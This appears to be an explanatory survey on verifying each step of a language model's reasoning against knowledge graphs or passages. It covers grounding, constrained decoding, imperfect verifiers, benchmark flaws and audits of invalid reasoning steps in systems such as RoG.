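# Checking each step of a language model's reasoning against a knowledge source: does it reduce ungrounded claims?

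## Reasoning paths, knowledge sources and when a step can be checked

Before answering a hard question, a large language model can write out a series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. Some of these steps may be made up. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, use "hallucination" to mean fluent text that is factually wrong or unsupported by outside evidence. One remedy is to compare the steps with a knowledge source, a body of recorded facts such as a graph, Wikipedia passages, or medical guidelines. Many systems don't do this. Those that do can check steps while the model is still writing, so that no later step builds on a bad one, or wait until the answer is complete.

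### Triples, graphs and paths

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, each of the form (entity, relation, entity). Freebase, the graph behind much of the research, holds about 88 million entities and 126 million triples, according to Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Evaluation of Chain-of-Thought in Multi-hop Reasoning with Knowledge Graphs*. Four triples are enough to show how reasoning over a graph works. These come from two Wikipedia passages in an example by Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*:

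- John Cecil, 7th Earl of Exeter → father → John Cecil, 6th Earl of Exeter
- John Cecil, 7th Earl of Exeter → mother → Elizabeth Brownlow
- John Cecil, 6th Earl of Exeter → father → John Cecil, 5th Earl of Exeter
- Elizabeth Brownlow → father → Sir John Brownlow, 3rd Baronet

To find the paternal grandfather of the 7th Earl, a system starts at the 7th Earl's entry, follows the "father" relation to the 6th Earl, and follows it again to the 5th Earl. Each move along a relation is a hop, and a question that needs more than one hop is a multi-hop question. The question about the 7th Earl does not mention the 6th Earl, who is the answer to the first hop and the starting point of the second. *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) calls such an entity a bridge entity.

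A reasoning path is the chain of steps from question to answer, written e₀ → e₁ → … → eₙ, where each eₖ is an entity and rₖ is the relation on the k-th arrow. In *FiDeLiS*, Sui, He and colleagues (2024) call a path valid if every triple (eₖ₋₁, rₖ, eₖ) exists in the graph. Each step in their notation is only a relation and a new entity, so it must start where the last one ended. A model writing free text can instead jump from one subject to another.

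Passages state the same kind of facts in sentences instead of arrows. The passage on the 7th Earl contains the words "His parents were John Cecil, 6th Earl of Exeter, and Elizabeth Brownlow", and a checker has to infer that they support the triple containing "father". With either kind of source, a step is grounded if the source supports it. Otherwise it is ungrounded, even if it is true.

### A correct answer after a wrong step

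In *Graph-constrained Reasoning*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked a model where the American football player JaMarcus Russell is from. Its reasoning path had one step, "place of birth, Tampa", but it answered "Mobile, Alabama", which is correct. A grader who checks only answers would give this response full marks, but the answer cannot have come from the step, since Tampa is in Florida. Presumably the model had learned the answer in training and did not use the path. Nguyen and colleagues suggest the same explanation for a pattern in their own results, that larger models may know the final answer without needing to reason to it. When Luo and colleagues restricted the model to paths that exist in Freebase, it wrote "Mobile" in both the path and the answer.

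The Tampa step does no harm to a reader who wants only the answer. But people also use reasoning paths for debugging and teaching, and software agents act on them. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) points out that in these uses one wrong step can do damage even if the final answer is right. Correct answers with invalid reasoning are common in some fields. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025), a survey, cites a finding that they reached 51.8% on olympiad-level mathematics problems.

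### In the source, true, or useful

A step can be in the source, be true, or help to answer the question, and it can have any one of these properties without the others. The table pairs questions with steps that a model might write. The question about Billy Giles is from *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021). According to the passages that accompany it, he died in Belfast.

| Question and source | Step | In the source | True | Helps |
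|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Peru? (a graph from 2015) | Peru's president is Ollanta Humala | yes | no | no |
| What currency is used where Billy Giles died? (passages that do not mention the port) | Belfast is a port | no | yes | no |
| The same question and passages | Billy Giles died in Glasgow | no | no | yes |
| Who is the 7th Earl's paternal grandfather? (the four triples above) | His mother is Elizabeth Brownlow | yes | yes | no |
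| The same question, with the third triple missing | The 6th Earl's father is the 5th Earl | no | yes | yes |

Glasgow also uses the pound sterling, so the false step about Billy Giles leads to the right answer. *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a real counterpart to the Peruvian case. The reference answer to the benchmark question "Who is the president of Peru now?" is still Humala, who left office in 2016, so an answer based on a false step is marked correct and one based on a true step is marked wrong.

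Ungrounded steps can therefore either contradict the source or add something it does not contain. Alansari and Luqman call the first intrinsic hallucination and the second extrinsic hallucination. Suppose the source gives only the name of the author of *Pride and Prejudice*. The answer "Charles Dickens" contradicts it. An answer that names the correct author and adds that she "completed the manuscript in 1797" goes beyond the source, but the added claim may be true. A rule that removes every ungrounded step would remove this claim as well as the contradiction.

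A reasoning path can consist entirely of grounded steps and still not prove its conclusion. Luo and colleagues give an example in which Alice is married to Bob, who is the father of Charlie, and infer that Alice could be Charlie's mother. She could also be his stepmother. Their restricted model found the historian Niall Ferguson's wife in a similar way, by going from Ferguson to a child and then to the child's other parent. The answer was right, but the path did not prove it, because two people can have a child without being married.

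Lee and Hockenmaier's terms distinguish such failures. Groundedness is agreement with the supplied information, validity is whether a step follows from earlier ones, coherence is whether earlier steps have introduced what a step needs, and utility is how much a step contributes to a correct answer. If the supplied text gives 1955 as the year of Einstein's death, the step "Einstein died in 1965" is ungrounded. If earlier steps give his birth year as 1879 and his age at death as 76, the same step is invalid. An instruction to add 42 to 16 is incoherent if nothing before it explains the 42. "Faithful", a popular term in the literature, has a less consistent meaning. Lee and Hockenmaier found it applied both to text that agrees with the question and earlier steps and to text that accurately reports how the model reached its answer. Luo and colleagues use it to mean only that the path exists in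 the graph.

### When to check

In whole-path generation there is no check. The model writes the complete path in one go and the system accepts it, Tampa included.

The earliest possible check acts on every token. In constrained decoding, tokens that would lead outside the permitted paths get zero probability. Luo and colleagues first collect the paths that start from the entities in the question, and then multiply the model's probability for each candidate token by a factor C:

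C = 1 if the path so far, with this token added, is the beginning of some collected path; C = 0 otherwise.

The collected paths continue from "JaMarcus Russell, place of birth" to "Mobile", so the model cannot write "Tampa" and there is no bad step to reject.

In the strict sense, a step check tests each completed step before the model starts the next. In Sui and colleagues' system, a model chooses a step from candidates in the graph. The system then checks whether the step follows from the earlier ones and whether the path is now enough to answer the question. If the path is enough, the search stops. *State-Centric Decision Process* (2026) applies the idea to passages. A model validates each hop, and if the plan has to change, the system keeps the approved hops and redoes only the rest. A final check compares the proposed answer with the approved chain.

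Another approach checks a whole plan at once. Zhang and colleagues have a model write a question, the expected answers and a single query for the entire path, written in the graph language SPARQL. The database runs the query, and the system accepts the item if the results match the expected answers. They use this check to produce test questions, but it would also work on an answer. A mismatch shows that the plan has a fault, but not which hop is wrong.

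Finally, a check can come after the answer is finished, when later steps have already built on earlier ones. Nguyen and colleagues look for the path in Freebase that corresponds to a completed chain of thought. In *Integrating Graphs, Large Language Models, and Agents*, Jelodar, Bai and colleagues (2026) describe a method that turns a response into a small graph and tests each part against the context. A follow-up tries to correct the parts that fail.

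Early checks work with less information. When a model asked for the 7th Earl's paternal grandfather starts with "mother, Elizabeth Brownlow", the step passes because the triple is in the graph. Only a comparison with the question shows that the path leads to the wrong grandfather. Nguyen and colleagues call such paths misguided, meaning that they are factually correct and connected from end to end but do not answer the question.

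### Lookup checks and judged checks

A lookup check is a mechanical test that shows only whether the graph contains a triple, and it gives the same result every time. With the right graphs, it rejects Tampa and passes both Elizabeth Brownlow and President Humala. It also needs steps that translate into triples, and Lee and Hockenmaier doubt that this kind of matching extends to common-sense questions or to mathematics beyond simple word problems.

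In a judged check, a model decides whether the evidence supports a step or whether the step follows logically. The judge may be a cross-encoder, which reads two sentences together and predicts whether one follows from the other, a process reward model, which is trained on labelled examples to score each step, or a general language model given instructions. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) prints instructions for a general language model acting as judge. The judge scores a whole trace from 1 to 5 for factuality, where 5 means that all statements are accurate and grounded in the problem and 1 means that there are major errors or completely unsupported claims. It also scores faithfulness, utility and coherence.

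A judge can handle passages and paraphrases, and it can consider relevance. It can also make mistakes, either by approving an invented step or by rejecting a correct one (a false rejection). Lookups also produce false rejections when the graph lacks a true fact. Lee and Hockenmaier warn that a judge tuned for one property may not be good at another. If the model that wrote the step also judges it, the check is a self-check, and a model that has just produced "Tampa" may well approve it. A separate model or program is an outside verifier.

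Some checks fall between the two kinds. Nguyen and colleagues do not require an exact match with Freebase. For each step they retrieve similar triples and compute a score:

score = (τ + h + t) / 3

Here τ is the similarity in meaning between the step and the triple, measured using a language model's numerical representations, and h and t run from 0 to 1 according to how fully the step names the triple's first and second entity. A score below 0.7 counts as a factual error. The framework's reported accuracy in tests against human experts is good, but the formula is lenient about relations. If the step names both entities in full, it passes with a τ of only 0.1. The step "Bob is Charlie's brother" could therefore pass when checked against the triple (Bob, father of, Charlie).

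### Benchmarks, and what the scores leave out

Two of the standard benchmarks, WebQSP and CWQ (ComplexWebQuestions), contain questions to be answered from Freebase. WebQSP, from *The Value of Semantic Parse Labeling for Knowledge Base Question Answering* (Yih, Richardson and colleagues, 2016), has 4,737 questions gathered from Google's search suggestions, each with a query that retrieves its answer. CWQ, from *The Web as a Knowledge-base for Answering Complex Questions* (Talmor and Berant, 2018), has 34,689 questions made by adding conditions or hops to WebQSP queries, such as "Where is the end of the river that originates in Shannon Pot?" *TRACE* (2026) still describes both as widely adopted. CWQ is the better test of long paths because WebQSP derives from an older collection in which 84% of the questions are simple, according to *A Survey on Complex Question Answering over Knowledge Base*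 (2020).

Three other benchmarks use Wikipedia passages. HotpotQA has 112,779 questions written by crowd workers, who also marked the sentences that support each answer. Ho and colleagues' 2WikiMultihopQA has 192,606 questions and gives the reasoning path for each as a set of triples from the Wikidata knowledge graph. MuSiQue has about 25,000 questions of two to four hops, built so that each hop needs the answer to the one before. *ConRAG* (2026) reports 2,417 answerable questions in MuSiQue's validation set, of which a little over half have two hops and 405 have four.

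MuSiQue was designed to address a weakness that Trivedi and colleagues demonstrate in HotpotQA. One HotpotQA question seems to require identifying Kurt Vonnegut as the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect* before naming the satirical novel for which he is best known. But the supplied passages mention only one person best known for a satirical novel, so a model can skip the first hop. Trivedi and colleagues also quantify the incentive to take such shortcuts. A model that gets each hop right independently with probability p completes k hops with probability pᵏ. If it can guess the last hop alone, it succeeds with probability r, however large k is. With p = 0.9 and k = 4, following every hop succeeds about 66% of the time, compared with 70% for a shortcut with r = 0.7.

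The reference answers also have faults. Zhang and colleagues judged only 52% of a sample of 100 WebQSP items correct, and 49.3% of 300 from CWQ. One WebQSP item asks where Andy Murray started playing tennis and gives "2005" as the answer. Yih and colleagues had found 94% of their WebQSP labels correct on a sample of 50. Both WebQSP samples are small, but that hardly accounts for the gap, because the two groups measured different things. Yih and colleagues told their annotators to write the query that would give the right answer if the graph were complete and correct, and they used the last version of Freebase, from August 2015. Zhang and colleagues compared the answers with the world a decade later and also marked down badly posed questions. In studies of step checking on WebQSP and CWQ, the checks and the reference answers usually come from the same graph, so a system can score well by agreeing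 with Freebase even where Freebase is out of date.

Hits@1, the most common score, is the share of questions for which a system's first answer is among the reference answers. It doesn't assess the path, so the JaMarcus Russell response counts as a success, and it doesn't penalize a system for missing other correct answers. Exact matching can also distort the score by marking "Australian dollar" wrong where the reference answer is "AUD". Luo and colleagues report a looser score, Hit, which gives credit if any of the system's predictions is correct. The two scores are easy to confuse. For RoG, an earlier system that retrieves paths from the graph, Luo and colleagues list a Hit of 85.7% on WebQSP, while Sui and colleagues list a Hits@1 of 83.15% from their own rerun.

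The validity ratio, from Sui and colleagues, looks at the path instead:

validity ratio = steps that exist in the graph / all steps generated

The ratio doesn't measure whether the steps are relevant or the final answer is correct, and it counts a true step as invalid if the graph lacks the fact or the model got the format wrong. Sui and colleagues give an example of a wrong answer reached through valid steps. They asked for the form of government of the country that uses the Iranian rial. ToG, a system in which a model explores the graph hop by hop, went from the rial to Iran, then to "Islamic republic", and then back to Iran. Every hop followed a relation in the graph, but the system answered "Iran" instead of "Islamic republic".

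Luo and colleagues' faithful reasoning ratio is the percentage of correctly answered questions for which the generated path exists in the graph. It doesn't count the paths behind wrong answers. If a system answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly, 45 of them with a path from the graph, its ratio is 75%, even if none of the paths behind the 40 wrong answers exist in the graph.

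## What theory predicts about checking steps instead of whole paths

A validity ratio measures single steps, so it can be fairly high even when most complete paths contain an error. If a step is valid in the ratio's sense with probability v whenever all the steps before it are valid, the probabilities multiply, as they do for Trivedi and colleagues' hops, and a path of n steps is fully valid with probability vⁿ. For v = 0.67, which matches a measured ratio, that probability is 0.67³ = 0.30 for three steps and 0.018 for ten.

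### What an imperfect checker recovers

Now add a checker that misses a share m of the invalid steps and wrongly rejects a share f of the valid ones. Of all the steps that the model proposes, the checker accepts a share a, and a share q of those accepted steps are valid:

a = v(1 − f) + (1 − v)m

q = v(1 − f) / a

If the checker catches 90% of invalid steps and rejects 5% of valid ones, then m = 0.10 and f = 0.05. The checker accepts a fraction a = 0.67 × 0.95 + 0.33 × 0.10 = 0.6695 of all steps, and a fraction q = 0.6365 / 0.6695 = 0.95 of the accepted steps are valid. A path of three accepted steps is then fully valid with probability q³ = 0.86, and a path of ten with probability q¹⁰ = 0.60.

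Accepting invalid steps does more harm than rejecting valid ones. Before the check, the odds that a step is valid are about 2 to 1. Acceptance multiplies these odds by (1 − f)/m, where f is the share of valid steps rejected and m is the share of invalid steps accepted. Here that factor is 9.5, so the odds become about 19 to 1. Halving m would double the odds, while eliminating false rejections would raise them by only about 5%. For a ten-step path to be fully valid 90% of the time, each accepted step must be valid about 99% of the time, which requires the checker to catch about 98% of invalid steps.

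*Give Up to Get More* (2026) uses the same algebra for retries of complete answers, and its measurements suggest that a 90% catch rate is optimistic for a judged check. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the best verifier tested had an AUROC of 0.76, meaning it scored a correct answer above an incorrect one 76% of the time. The next best had an AUROC of 0.60, and guessing would give 0.5. With the better verifier, the method achieved about half the gain possible with a perfect one. These verifiers did not use a knowledge source, so a lookup check could do much better on steps that translate into triples.

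### Retrying a step or discarding the path

After rejecting a step, a system can generate that step again until a version passes. If a share a of steps pass, this takes an average of 1/a attempts per step, or n/a for a path of n steps. The system can instead write complete paths and discard any that contain a rejected step. Only a share aⁿ of paths survive, so it generates an average of n/aⁿ steps for each path it keeps. With a = 0.6695, a three-step path takes about 4.5 generated steps with retries and 10 with discarding. A ten-step path takes about 15 with retries and 550 with discarding.

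Both methods keep only accepted steps, so the surviving paths are equally valid. Much of the waste in discarding whole paths comes from finishing paths that already contain a step the checker will reject. A system that starts again from the question at the first rejection generates (a⁻ⁿ − 1)/(1 − a) steps on average, or about 7 for a three-step path and 164 for a ten-step one. None of these figures include the computation needed to run the checker.

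The table applies the formulas to ten-step paths and to checkers of different quality.

| Checker | Accepted steps that are valid | Ten-step paths fully valid | Steps generated with retries | Steps generated with discarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 2% | 10 | 10 |
| Misses 10%, wrongly rejects 5% | 95% | 60% | 15 | 550 |
| Misses 50%, wrongly rejects 5% | 79% | 10% | 12 | 91 |
| Misses 10%, wrongly rejects 30% | 93% | 51% | 20 | 9,800 |
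| Misses 2%, wrongly rejects 5% | 99% | 90% | 16 | 830 |

A checker that misses half of the errors takes little compute to run, but it leaves an invalid step in nine out of ten paths. Frequent false rejections hardly affect validity, though they make discarding take a great deal of compute.

Real systems also limit the number of retries. If the checker accepts a proposal with probability Z, it rejects all of C proposals with probability (1 − Z)^C (*Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, 2026). The system then needs a fallback. With Z = 0.6695 and three tries per step, 3.6% of steps need the fallback, and 31% of ten-step paths need it at least once. With five tries per step, the share of paths falls to 4%. If the fallback is to give no answer, those paths reduce coverage.

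### When the model repeats its mistake

The calculation assumes that v, m and f are the same at every step and that each retry is independent of earlier attempts. The second assumption is doubtful, because a model that has learned the wrong birthplace for JaMarcus Russell may write "Tampa" on every retry.

In an extreme case with the same average, the model always writes a valid step at 67% of steps and always writes an invalid one at the other 33%. Retrying the invalid steps would never produce a valid one. A lookup check would reject the same triple every time, and the system would have to give up. A judged check can vary from one attempt to the next, so if it accepts an invalid step 10% of the time, it will let one through after ten tries on average. The table shows what happens to three-step paths as the system allows more tries.

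| Tries allowed per step | Paths completed | Completed paths that are fully valid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 86% |
| 3 | 44% | 69% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 30% |

With unlimited retries, the system answers every question and its paths are no better than unchecked ones. In this case the checker is useful only if the system stops after a rejection. Discarding whole paths has the same problem, because the new path repeats the old mistake.

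There is some evidence for systematic errors of this kind. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Hallucinations Arise?*, trained small language models from scratch to find paths in artificial graphs. In one experiment the graph had ten nodes, and each task supplied only part of it. Early in training, the models used connections from the full graph that were missing from the part supplied (path reuse). Later in training, on tasks where the models had to rely on memory, they shortened routes they had seen frequently by skipping an intermediate node (path compression). If large models behave similarly, a retry may well produce the same shortcut. A lookup would catch it, since the graph has no such triple. Path reuse is harder to catch, because a check against the full graph would pass a step that the supplied passages do not support.

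### Two branches

Checking each step appears to take less computation than checking whole paths, but it gives the same paths only if the chance of a valid continuation does not depend on the steps already chosen.

This example reuses the question about the 7th Earl of Exeter's paternal grandfather and the four triples in the graph. Suppose a model starts with "father, 6th Earl" or "mother, Elizabeth Brownlow", each with probability 0.5. After "father", it writes "father, 5th Earl" with probability 0.9 and otherwise invents a name. It is less reliable on the Brownlows, so after "mother" it writes "father, Sir John Brownlow" with probability 0.1 and otherwise invents a name. The checker looks up each step in the graph without error.

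If the system samples whole paths and discards those with an invented name, the path to the 5th Earl survives with probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and the path to Sir John with probability 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, so 90% of the surviving paths reach the right grandfather. If the system instead checks each step and retries any that fail, both first steps pass because both are in the graph. The model then retries the second step until it passes, whichever branch it is on. Half of the paths therefore end at Sir John, and only 50% of the answers are correct, even though every path is in the graph under both methods.

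Retrying individual steps now also takes more generation than sampling whole paths. It averages about 6.6 generated steps, compared with four, because a model that has started with "mother" needs about ten tries for its second step. Constrained decoding would avoid the retries by blocking the invented names, but like retrying, it would split the paths 50–50.

*AdapTrack* (2025) gives the general rule. At each step of a path s, add up the probability that the model assigns to all permitted continuations, and multiply these sums along the path to get Z(s). Filtering step by step changes the relative probability of two valid paths as follows:

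P_local(s) / P_local(s′) = [P(s) / P(s′)] × [Z(s′) / Z(s)]

For the two grandfathers this is (0.45 / 0.05) × (0.1 / 0.9) = 1. Checking each step raises the probability of paths through places where the model would usually have gone wrong. Whether this lowers accuracy depends on the model. In the example, the model happened to be uncertain about the Brownlows, who were on the wrong branch. If it had known the Brownlows well and the Earls badly, the same distortion would have raised the share of correct answers from 10% to 50%.

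Checking each step can also lead a system into a dead end. If the knowledge source lacks the triple that names Elizabeth Brownlow's father, "mother" still passes the check, although no valid second step exists. A system that cannot go back then fails half the time. A system that samples whole paths discards the failures and eventually finds the 5th Earl, but *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) points out that there is no guarantee on how many samples it will have to reject first.

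*Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes the same failure in computer-readable text. A model can keep opening brackets, each allowed at the time, until it has no room left to close them. To prevent this, the paper's method works backwards from the permitted endings, marks every state from which the model can still reach one, and blocks moves to any other state. Luo and colleagues' decoding constraint has a similar effect because it permits only the beginnings of complete paths.

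Looking ahead prevents dead ends but leaves the distortion, because a yes-or-no mark does not show how likely the model is to finish a path well. To correct the distortion, Dang and colleagues estimate that likelihood with a simpler statistical model. They also use sequential Monte Carlo, which extends many partial paths in parallel, weights them, and repeatedly replaces low-weight paths with copies of high-weight ones. The results approach those of whole-path sampling as the number of parallel paths grows.

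### How much a perfect checker can save

In *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, Botta, Li and colleagues (2025) study a model that writes a string one token at a time, where the finished string must satisfy a constraint. They measure efficiency by the number of calls to the model. Their process verifier determines, without error, whether an unfinished string can be completed in a way that satisfies the constraint.

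They first prove that the task can be infeasible without such a verifier. In one construction, a string of D zeros and ones must contain an even number of ones. The model's last digit makes the number of ones odd after every beginning except one secret beginning, and the model's behavior on earlier digits doesn't reveal which beginning that is. Any algorithm needs at least 2^(D−1) calls on average, which is 524,288 for D = 20. A second theorem shows that generation can be NP-hard, meaning that no fast general method is known, even when checking a finished string is fast.

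The verifier can reduce the number of calls exponentially. Suppose the only acceptable string is D zeros and the model picks each digit, 0 or 1, at random. Writing whole strings until one is right takes D × 2^D calls on average, compared with 2D if the verifier checks each digit. These are the formulas n/aⁿ and n/a from above, with n = D and a = 0.5. Botta and colleagues also prove that checking each token distorts the distribution of outputs. If a string of two digits must contain at least one zero, 00, 01 and 10 should each appear a third of the time, but token-by-token checking produces 10 half the time.

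A lookup check is weaker than the verifier the theorem assumes, because it shows only that a triple exists, not whether the path can still be completed properly. A program can search ahead to determine whether a path can stay in the graph for a fixed number of hops. It generally cannot determine whether the path can still answer the question, because that would require knowing which relations it calls for. The hardness results also come from specially built tasks with long strings. If every entity had 20 outgoing triples, there would be only 8,000 three-hop paths from a given start, few enough for an ordinary search to list. The exponential saving is therefore modest for short paths, as the earlier figures of 4.5 and 10 steps suggest.

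Their algorithm can erase the last several tokens after a rejection instead of just one, an idea that carries over directly. In the example of the Earl, it would let the system withdraw "mother" when the next hop fails. When a language model wrote test cases for Python functions, backtracking with a trained, imperfect verifier improved accuracy and diversity and reduced computation.

### Small errors over a long path

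A judged check often gives a score instead of a verdict. In *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) study the effect of slightly inaccurate scores. In their setting, the ideal score for a partial response is the average reward of the complete responses the model would write from there. A sampler that weights each possible next step by this score produces exactly the same distribution as whole-response rejection, sometimes with exponentially less computation. Real scores are estimates, and they prove that the errors in these estimates can build up.

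In their first example, the model picks each letter at random from a, b and c, and any string without a c earns a reward. The scores are correct except after an a, where they are too high by a factor of 1 + ε. The sampler therefore picks a with probability (1 + ε)/(2 + ε) instead of one half. With ε = 0.1, a string of 100 letters contains about 52 a's instead of 50, which is hard to notice. A string of 10,000 contains about 5,238 instead of 5,000, nearly five standard deviations too many. In general, the distance from the right distribution grows with ε√H, where H is the length, until the two distributions barely overlap. No string contains a c, so the error affects only which valid strings appear. On a path of three or four hops, this drift would be slight.

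The second example is closer to the problem with knowledge paths. Each score arrives one step late, so it reflects the previous choice and doesn't help with the current one. A sampler that only moves forward then chooses as if it had no scores. "Mother, Elizabeth Brownlow" is a choice of this kind, because it passes a lookup and the problem appears one hop later.

The proposed algorithm, VGB, can erase steps as well as add them. Half the time it stays where it is, for technical reasons. Otherwise, it either adds a step, with probability proportional to the model's probability for that step times the step's score, or erases the latest step, with probability proportional to the current score. The finished responses provably come arbitrarily close to the right distribution if the final reward is exact and every intermediate score is within a constant factor of the ideal one. The number of moves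 grows roughly as H³, or H² with a refinement. In experiments on artificial strings and Python test cases, VGB generally matched the target distribution better than forward-only sampling, but it usually needed more computation.

*On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (Zhu and Lu, 2026) reaches a compatible result for sequential Monte Carlo. It measures error as the disagreement between a partial path's score and the scores of its possible continuations. If this error is at most of order 1/T for a path of T steps, the computation required grows polynomially with T instead of exponentially. The paper also proves that without a small enough error, exponential computation is unavoidable in the worst case. The 1/T limit is less strict than it looks for short paths, and it fits with the constant factor in the VGB theorem because errors of size c/T compound over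 T steps to a factor of less than e^c, however long the path.

Neither guarantee covers the checker with 90% and 5% error rates. A false rejection gives a score of zero to a step that could lead to a valid answer, and zero is not within any constant factor of a positive number. A backtracking algorithm can recover from a misleading score, but it will never enter a branch that the checker has scored zero. Where false rejections are likely, as with an incomplete graph, the theory supports lowering a step's score rather than banning the step. The VGB theorem also requires an exact reward at the end. A lookup can provide an exact reward for whether the path is in the graph, but not for whether the answer is right.

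### Whether training needs labels on every step

The step labels needed to train process reward models are expensive. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, ask whether labels on whole paths are enough. They compare two sets of recorded paths for reinforcement learning, one with a reward for every step and one with only the total reward. They prove that learning from totals needs no more data than learning from step rewards, up to factors polynomial in the length of the path. This holds if the recorded paths visit the learned policy's states and actions often enough.

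A reward model could get every path's total right while overrating one step and underrating another, because the errors cancel. But when many recorded paths pass through the same state, the parts before and after it occur in many combinations, and errors that cancel in one combination show up in others. A knowledge graph seems well suited to this, since many paths pass through the same entity. In free text, the state is usually everything written so far, so different beginnings never lead to the same state. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their condition then applies to whole paths, which can make it exponentially harder to meet.

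The theorem also assumes that step rewards add up, whereas a path is valid only if every step is, which makes validity a product. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) shows that for sums, the penalty for labelling only the total is one extra factor of H, the number of steps. For an all-or-nothing outcome, a learner may need on the order of 2^H recorded paths, because nearly every path fails and a failure does not show which step was wrong. The paper's formula puts the threshold for a given level of performance at 2^(H−2) paths, which is 2 for three steps, 256 for ten and about 268 million for thirty. This requirement hardly matters for three-hop questions but would be prohibitive for long chains.

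Results are also mixed when the learner can explore instead of relying on recorded paths. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives an efficient method that uses only final rewards, but it also constructs two-step problems that are easy with step rewards and exponentially hard without them.

All these results concern the labels used to train a model or checker. They do not show that a finished system can do without step checks, because a model trained only on outcomes can still write "Tampa", which a lookup can prevent.

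### A guarantee for the finished answer

Error rates compound across steps, so a guarantee for the whole answer would be more useful. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) obtains one by splitting a finished answer into claims and deleting those with low confidence. The method treats claims separately, so it can delete step 2 of a calculation and keep step 3, which depends on it. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to reasoning. It defines an answer as coherently factual if each claim follows from the question, the earlier claims and an accepted body of knowledge.

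A language model first draws a graph showing which claims depend on which. Each claim gets a risk score based on how rarely it appears in five alternative answers to the same question. The method then deletes every claim above a risk threshold and every claim that depends on it. To set the threshold, people check a calibration set of answers for errors, and the method finds the highest threshold for each answer that would remove all its errors. With 99 calibration answers and a permitted error rate of α = 0.1, it picks the highest threshold that would remove all errors from 90 of the 99 answers.

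The theorem guarantees that a new filtered answer is coherently factual with probability at least 1 − α, provided that the calibration answers and the new one are exchangeable. This roughly means that they come from the same mix of questions in no particular order. The theorem does not require good risk scores or even a good dependency graph. Poor scores make the method delete more, and an empty answer satisfies the guarantee.

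On mathematics problems, Rubin-Toles and colleagues reached 90% factuality while keeping close to 80% of the claims, but only 64% of the error-free answers at this level still contained a correct final answer. They also gave the filtered answers back to the model and asked it to fill in the gaps. With α = 0.05, this reduced the error rate from 28% to 10%. When they had filtered claims separately, the rate fell only to 26%. This gives some support to the central idea of step checking, that a model does better when it builds on coherent steps.

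This method filters the answer after it is complete, so it cannot prevent the model from making errors. Its guarantee could still be useful for knowledge paths because their dependencies are simple. Each hop depends on the one before it, so deleting one hop deletes all that follow. Risk scores could come from a lookup instead of the five alternative answers. However, the guarantee is an average over questions like those in the calibration set, so it could fail for a new topic on which the graph has more gaps. It also does not require relevance, so "The 7th Earl's mother was Elizabeth Brownlow" would pass as a coherently factual answer to the question about his grandfather.

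## Audits of how many steps are ungrounded

The 0.67 validity used in the calculations above comes from an audit of RoG (Reasoning on Graphs), a system that answers questions from Freebase. Sui and colleagues looked up the steps that RoG generated for WebQSP questions and found that 67% were valid. The other 33% had a format error or did not exist in the graph. Users may or may not see these invalid steps, depending on how RoG works.

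### RoG's plans

*Reasoning on Graphs* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2023) answers a question in three stages. A language model first writes a plan, which is a sequence of relations without entities. For the question "Who is the brother of Justin Bieber?" the plan could be "child of, has son". A search program then starts at Justin Bieber's entry in the knowledge graph and collects every path that follows those relations. Finally, the same model reads the question and the paths and writes an answer with an explanation.

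The model, a version of LLaMA2-Chat-7B, writes the plan without consulting the graph, so it relies on its training for which of Freebase's roughly 20,000 relations exist and what they connect. Luo, Li and colleagues trained it on the shortest graph paths between the entities in a question and those in its answer. For each new question, RoG uses the model's three most probable plans.

If a plan contains a relation that Freebase lacks, or one that the current entity does not have, the search finds no matching path and drops the plan, so the invalid step does not reach the final stage as a fact. The search thus already checks the plan against Freebase. The system loses information when a plan fails, and if all three plans fail, the model has to answer from memory. When Luo, Li and colleagues removed the planning stage, RoG's F1 on WebQSP fell from 70.8% to 49.7%. F1 combines precision, the share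 of a system's answers that are right, with recall, the share of the right answers that it finds.

Sui and colleagues' 33% probably describes RoG's plans, because the RoG output they print for the question about the Iranian rial consists only of relations. The first relation is a country's form of government, which a currency cannot have, yet RoG still answered "Islamic republic". If the audit did count plans, the share of invented steps in what RoG shows its users could be much lower than 33%. It may not be zero, because nothing checks the model's final explanation.

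The paths that the search keeps can still lead to wrong answers. Luo, Li and colleagues scored the answers at the ends of all the collected paths, without a model choosing among them. Precision was 47% on WebQSP and 19% on CWQ, although every path existed in Freebase. When the model chose among them, precision rose to 75% and 58%.

Luo and colleagues also use the 33% figure to motivate their method, graph-constrained decoding. They cite Sui and colleagues for it, so both papers report the same measurement. They call the whole 33% "hallucination errors", although part of it is bad formatting.

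### Chains of thought matched to Freebase

Nguyen and colleagues audited models without access to a graph. They used 1,421 questions from CWQ and 1,813 from GrailQA, another Freebase benchmark, all with at least two hops. They gave each model five worked examples, and it wrote a chain of thought in a fixed format. A program matched every step with a triple, using the similarity score described earlier, and joined the triples into a path. The path counted as valid only if it had no factual error, was connected, and led from the question's entity to a correct answer.

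The table gives their scores in percent. The models date from 2023.

| Model | CWQ, answer | CWQ, valid path | GrailQA, answer | GrailQA, valid path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 36.5 | 25.2 | 16.4 | 2.1 |
| Qwen 7B | 32.5 | 19.4 | 13.4 | 1.6 |
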